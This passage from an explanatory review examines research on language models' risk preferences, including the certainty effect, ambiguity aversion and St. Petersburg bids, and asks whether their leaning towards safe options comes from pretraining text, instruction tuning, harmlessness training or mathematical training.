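Larger and newer models gave more human-like answers to the preference questions. Claude 2 matched the majority of people on one of the six questions, the small Claude 3 Haiku on three and the larger Claude 3 Opus on four. On the belief questions, larger and newer models gave answers that were less human-like and more often correct. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two of the ten questions correctly, Gemini 1.5 Flash five and Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten.

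Six questions is a small sample, and because they are famous, a larger model may just repeat the published answers. Payne wrote new stories with three options to make this less likely. Bini and colleagues also found that telling models to think as a rational investor made their answers somewhat more rational. Payne's symbolic prompt, which included formulas and a request for a full analysis, probably pushed the models much further in that direction.

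The two sets of results are compatible if calculating expected values affects a model's choice only when one option has a higher expected value. One gamble did in most of Liu and colleagues' problems, so a model could choose by calculating. In Payne's stories the options had equal expected values, so the story could still influence a model that had calculated them. This would explain why Payne found only a limited correlation between calculating expected values and resisting the framing, and no consistent advantage for reasoning models.

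Kahneman and Tversky's respondents did not have to establish that their options were equal in expected value before choosing, whereas o3 did so in the answer that Payne prints. The comparison lacks results from people in o3's position, who have worked out the three expected values, agreed that they are the same and then have to pick one. If nearly all of them took the certain 0.5, Payne's description of a shared heuristic would have much better support.

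The models in both comparisons are now old. Bini and colleagues began in 2023 and tested models up to the generation of Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. Results from 2026 do not continue the trend towards human-like preferences. In Mikaelson and colleagues' basic task, OpenAI's models moved closer to risk neutrality from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.6, but Claude Opus 5 remained cautious when choosing on behalf of people.

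Some tests from 2026 instead found that models exaggerate a human tendency. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models had to choose between an urn with equal numbers of red and blue balls and an urn with an unknown mixture. Drawing a red ball won the same prize from either urn. People tend to prefer the urn with the known mixture, which is called ambiguity aversion. Most of the models chose that urn almost every time, far more consistently than people usually do.

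This result is ambiguous in the same way as Payne's. A chooser who cares only about the chance of winning, and has no reason to expect more red balls than blue in the unknown urn, should treat both urns as 50% bets. The instructions required exactly one answer, so it is unclear whether the models were strongly averse to unknown odds or judged the urns equal and broke the tie in favour of the known one.

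## Where the leaning towards safe options comes from

In Mikaelson and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol took the certain option when options tied, wherever it appeared in the list. Option order cannot explain that choice, so the leaning presumably comes from the model's training. Payne attributes it to everyday language. Other possible sources are the finance and decision theory in the training text and the later training that turns a model into a careful assistant.

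Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text, which produces a base model. In instruction tuning, it learns from examples of requests and good responses. Many developers then add reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the responses that people prefer. Developers also train reasoning models on tasks such as mathematics. Comparing versions of one model from before and after a stage can show whether that stage introduced a tendency.

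### Two meanings of "emergent"

The title of Payne's paper says that prospect theory "emerges" in language models. The word can mean that a behaviour appeared without anyone training the model to show it, or that it appears only in models above a certain size.

Payne's experiment is relevant only to the first meaning, because he did not compare models of different sizes. Plausibly, nobody deliberately trained GPT-4o or o3 to prefer safe lotteries, but OpenAI has not published the training data that would settle this.

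The evidence that the leaning appears only above a certain model size is thin. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, found a stronger certainty effect in a version of Google's Flan-T5 with 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) than in one with 3 billion, but two sizes are too few to show a threshold. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model by current standards, was already risk averse in Buchanan and Foster's portfolio task. The leaning is therefore emergent at most in the sense that it is an unplanned by-product, and its source remains an open question.

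### Three possible sources

Payne hypothesizes that models absorb attitudes to risk from everyday language. Besides "a bird in the hand," he cites "what we have, we hold" for people who are ahead and "desperate times call for desperate measures" for people who are behind. Proverbs therefore recommend either caution or gambling, depending on the situation.

Finance textbooks and courses teach Markowitz's rule that an investor should choose the option with lower variance when expected returns are equal. A model trained on many worked examples of this rule could learn to compare the averages first and the variances second.

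Assistant training might produce caution in a different way. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and avoid harmful advice, and a model might extend that habit to gambles that couldn't harm anyone.

These hypotheses lead to different expectations about models at different stages of training.

| Source of the caution | Base models | Instruction-tuned models | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
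| Everyday language | Already cautious, depending on the wording | About as cautious as their base models | Cautious in stories, less so in calculations |
| Textbooks | Cautious when a question resembles an exercise | Apply the rule more reliably | Follow expected value and take the safer option at ties |
| Assistant training | Little caution | More cautious, even at a cost in expected value | Cautious unless mathematical training counteracts it |

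Payne's data include a small test of the language hypothesis, because he gave the models his border dispute in both English and French, with the same odds. Describing the dispute as an opportunity instead of a threat raised the rate of choosing to negotiate by 42 percentage points in English but only 15 in French. The models also chose to escalate in 12 of 245 French answers and in none of the English ones. The language of a story can therefore change how much risk a model takes. But this is a single story, and the translation may have changed its tone, so the result does not show that French carries different maxims about risk.

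### Before and after instruction tuning

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues tested base and tuned models on questions like the pair Kahneman and Tversky used to show the certainty effect. The score is the share of answers choosing the smaller prize when it was certain, minus the share choosing it when it was uncertain. Kahneman and Tversky's respondents would score 0.45.

| Model family | Base model | Tuned models |
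|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.00 | 0.24 (text-davinci-002), 0.67 (text-davinci-003) |
| T5 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.03 | 0.29 |

The scores were higher after tuning in all three families, although the difference for T5 was not statistically significant. The highest-scoring model was text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had also trained with human feedback. At first sight, these results support the assistant-training hypothesis.

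A base model may, however, score zero because it does not recognise the question as a request for a choice. After the researchers showed the Mistral base model a few unrelated choices, such as one between a white and a black shirt, its score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, slightly above the tuned model's 0.29. The base model had apparently acquired the certainty effect in pretraining but needed the examples to show it. The other base models' scores stayed low.

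In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) followed this up with a method they call cross-tuning. They tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's. They repeated every combination with three random seeds and measured 32 cognitive biases. Models with the same base had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same instruction data. The same was true of versions of Llama 2 and Mistral tuned by other developers.

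This supports pretraining as the source of the overall pattern of biases only. Instruction tuning does not always make certainty more attractive. In the published tuned versions of the two models, the certainty effect rose from 0.09 to 0.17 for T5 but fell from 0.00 to −0.13 for OLMo. The two base models differ in size and design as well as training text, so cross-tuning cannot show that the text was responsible, let alone the proverbs in it.

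Tuning seems to make a small difference to attitudes to risk more broadly. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) gave six open-weight models a 13-question test that financial planners use, in which a higher score means more willingness to take risks. Tuning lowered the score from 27.8 to 25.6 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 26.9 to 22.7 for Qwen2.5-7B, but Wang and colleagues place all six models in the test's "average" band.

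Tuning had a larger effect on how predictable the choices were. Wang and colleagues fitted many kinds of utility function to each model's choices between two lotteries, then tested the best one on further choices. It predicted 70% of them correctly for the Llama base model and 94% for the tuned version. For Qwen, the figures were 75% and 83%. The best-fitting functions were often not concave, so more predictable choices were not necessarily more cautious.

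The questions that Wang and colleagues built include 10,000 in which the two lotteries have the same expected value but different variances. Comparing how often the base and tuned versions choose the safer lottery in those questions would test for a tie-break much more directly than the financial planners' questionnaire does.

### Training for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty

The most direct evidence for the assistant-training hypothesis comes from *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025). They first measured the risk preferences of 50 models with five tasks, each repeated 100 times. Models that ranked as safer on a public leaderboard tended to be more risk averse, but the relationship was weak. On two of the tasks, the safety ranking accounted for only 8% to 9% of the variation in the risk ranking. Safer models might also differ from the others in size, age or training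 text, any of which could affect how they treat risk.

To get from correlation to cause, Ouyang and colleagues changed the ethical training of individual models. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and small versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral on 178 examples of helpful, harmless and honest answers, then gave them the risk tasks again. For each model, they compared the change in its risk-taking, ΔR, with the change in its score on ethical questions, ΔE:

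ΔR = a + b × ΔE.

Because each model is compared with its own earlier version, its size, design and pretraining cannot explain the difference. The slope b was negative in all four tasks analyzed. A ten percent rise in the ethics score lowered risk appetite by 2% to 8%, depending on the task. At the upper end, a model with $10 to invest would bet about 81 cents less. These estimates come from the five fine-tuned models, not from the 50 in the first comparison.

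Mistral, which had the lowest ethics scores to begin with, changed the most.

| Task | Original Mistral | After training on all three principles |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take risks, from 0 to 10 | 6.28 | 4.05 |
| Amount bet out of $10 | 5.65 | 1.05 |
| Amount bet out of $100 | 58.75 | 0 |
| Choice among six gambles, from 1 (safest) to 6 | 4.05 | 2 |
| Investment in a share index fund, from 0 to 10 | 5.84 | 3.49 |

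The choice among six gambles shows that the leaning towards safe options is more than tie-breaking. The fifth and sixth gambles both have an expected value of 36 and differ only in their spread, so a model that maximised expected value and broke ties towards safety would choose the fifth. The retrained Mistral averaged a score of 2, which corresponds to the second gamble. That gamble has an expected value of 30, a sixth less than the maximum.

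Ouyang and colleagues considered whether the models had simply learned to avoid the word "risk", which appears in some of the harmlessness examples. The word does not appear in the helpfulness or honesty examples, yet training on those also made Mistral more cautious.

The possibility that the training damaged the model is harder to rule out. After training on all three principles, Mistral bet nothing even when the prompt told it to love risk, which Ouyang and colleagues take as a sign of lasting risk aversion. But the version trained only on harmlessness bet $9.00 out of $10 under the same instruction, more than the original model's $8.16. The fully trained version's score on a sentiment test also fell from 70% to 17%, and its forecasts of companies' investment lost their predictive power. Its score on a broader test of intelligence fell only from 29% to 25%, though. Fine-tuning another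 copy of the original model on the same amount of unrelated conversation would show how much of the change came from the ethical content.

The result also provides little evidence about GPT-4o, the model Payne tested. GPT-4o already answered 92% to 98% of the ethical questions correctly, so the extra training hardly changed its ethics score or its attitude to risk. It remains unknown whether OpenAI's original training had made the model cautious.

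### Mathematical training

Assistant training does not seem to be the only influence on how cautious models are. Developers train both reasoning and conversational models to be helpful and harmless, yet Ge and colleagues found a clear split between the two kinds when they compared 20 models with an imaginary chooser that always maximises expected value. Among the leading commercial models, the reasoning models' choices had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with that chooser's, while the conversational models' correlations were below 0.5.

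Commercial models differ from one another in too many ways to isolate the cause, so Ge and colleagues also compared open models from the same families. The ordinary instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B behaved like the conversational group, while its mathematical version behaved like the reasoning group. Pairs of Qwen3-30B and Olmo-3-7B models, one tuned for conversation and one for reasoning, showed the same difference. They conclude that training for mathematical reasoning is a key difference between the groups.

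Ge and colleagues also examined versions of the Olmo models saved after successive stages of fine-tuning. Neither training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers nor the final stage of reinforcement learning had a systematic effect. They suspect that the split arises in the first stage, when the models learn from example responses. The conversational Olmo model started from a copy of the reasoning model saved after that stage, so its later training on conversational examples may have weakened an existing tendency to follow expected value.

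It is hard to separate the effect of what a reasoning model has learned from the effect of the reasoning it writes before answering. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the written reasoning matters. Their utility functions predicted the choices of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model, only 60% of the time, the lowest rate among the six models. But the study limited every answer to 50 tokens, which leaves almost no room for a calculation.

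Ge and colleagues' results cannot show how reasoning models treat ties, because they used only three pairs of lotteries and none had equal expected values:

- an 80% chance of 5,000, or 3,500 for certain;
- a 33% chance of 100, or a 34% chance of 96;
- a 10% chance of 7, or a 20% chance of 4.

Each pair also appeared as losses. In all three pairs, a chooser with the utility function x^a would make the same choices as a risk-neutral one for any exponent a between about 0.74 and 1.23, including a mildly risk-averse chooser with an exponent of 0.9. A reasoning model could therefore choose the option with the higher expected value every time in this experiment and still slightly prefer safer options.

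### Cautious bids in the St. Petersburg game

A cautious answer may also come from something other than human-like caution. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* with the St. Petersburg game, whose expected value is infinite. They asked 28 models, including o3, for the most they would pay to play a version with prizes starting at $2.

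At a temperature of 0.7, 26 of the models named a finite sum, and the median bid was $10. People also offer small sums. Huang and colleagues then changed the game to see whether the models' bids changed as people's would. One variant ended after at most 20 tosses, which reduces the expected value to $21. In this variant, 26 of the 28 models followed the expected value. If caution explained their low bids in the original game, they should have offered less than $21 here.

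A person who pays $21 for the shortened game loses money in 15 rounds out of 16, so a bid that high includes no allowance for risk. Bidding $21 is also inconsistent with bidding $10 for the full game, which always pays at least as much as the shortened one. Given the medians, at least 11 models must have made this mistake.

In another variant, the models had $10,000 and could play 100 times at the same price, so they could afford at most $100 a game. About half bid exactly $100. Changes that should affect a person's caution often had less influence. When Huang and colleagues told the 28 models that they worked as a produce sorter, a nurse or an IT manager, only 4 to 6 of them, depending on the temperature, raised their bids steadily with income, as the researchers would expect people to do.

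Those expectations come from earlier research. Huang and colleagues did not run the same prompts with human participants, so the labels "human-like" and "not human-like" are approximate. The inconsistency between the models' own bids does not depend on those labels.

Huang and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of three Qwen models and found that tuning lowered the bid in 25 of 48 comparisons, left it unchanged in 18 and raised it in 5. This agrees with the evidence that instruction tuning makes models somewhat more cautious. But tuning seldom made the pattern of bids across the variants more human-like. They leave open whether the patterns come from the training text, the tuning, safety policies or the prominence of certain numbers in the prompt.

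The contrast between the two games suggests that models become cautious when expected value doesn't give them a usable answer. Most models report the expected value when it is finite, but when it is infinite they rely on something else, perhaps a learned sense of what a reasonable bid looks like. A tie between lotteries poses a similar problem, because expected value can't decide between them.

### Which source could produce a safe tie-break

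GPT-5-nano almost always took the better gamble in Marks and Vollberg's experiment but usually took the sure amount when the expected values were equal. Of the three hypotheses, only the textbook one predicts both results without further assumptions, because its proposed rule applies only when the expected values are equal. o3's answer in Payne's experiment also addresses expected values first and risk second.

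A model that took the proverb about the bird in the hand literally would refuse many good gambles. With an 80% chance of catching both birds in the bush, for example, going after them yields 1.6 birds on average, 0.6 more than keeping the one in the hand. Llama 4 Maverick refused many good gambles in Marks and Vollberg's experiment, and the caution that Ouyang and colleagues produced in Mistral also reduced expected value.

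Proverbs or assistant training could still give a model a slight leaning towards safety that shows only at ties, if mathematical training has also taught it to follow expected value. When one option is better on average, the calculation outweighs the leaning. When the options have equal expected value, even a very slight leaning can decide every answer. On this account, mathematical training confines an existing preference for safety to ties.

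The evidence does not yet distinguish this account from the textbook hypothesis. None of these experiments varied the amount of finance or decision theory in a model's training text, and the comparisons between base and tuned models mostly used choices with different expected values. The Olmo 3 models would allow a better test, because their developer has published versions from each stage of training. An experimenter could give every version Payne's three lotteries in shuffled order. If the base model already preferred the sure thing, that preference could not have come from assistant training. Removing the sure thing would then help show whether the preference came from textbooks or from the proverb about the bird in the hand, since only the textbook rule would still favour the coin flip.
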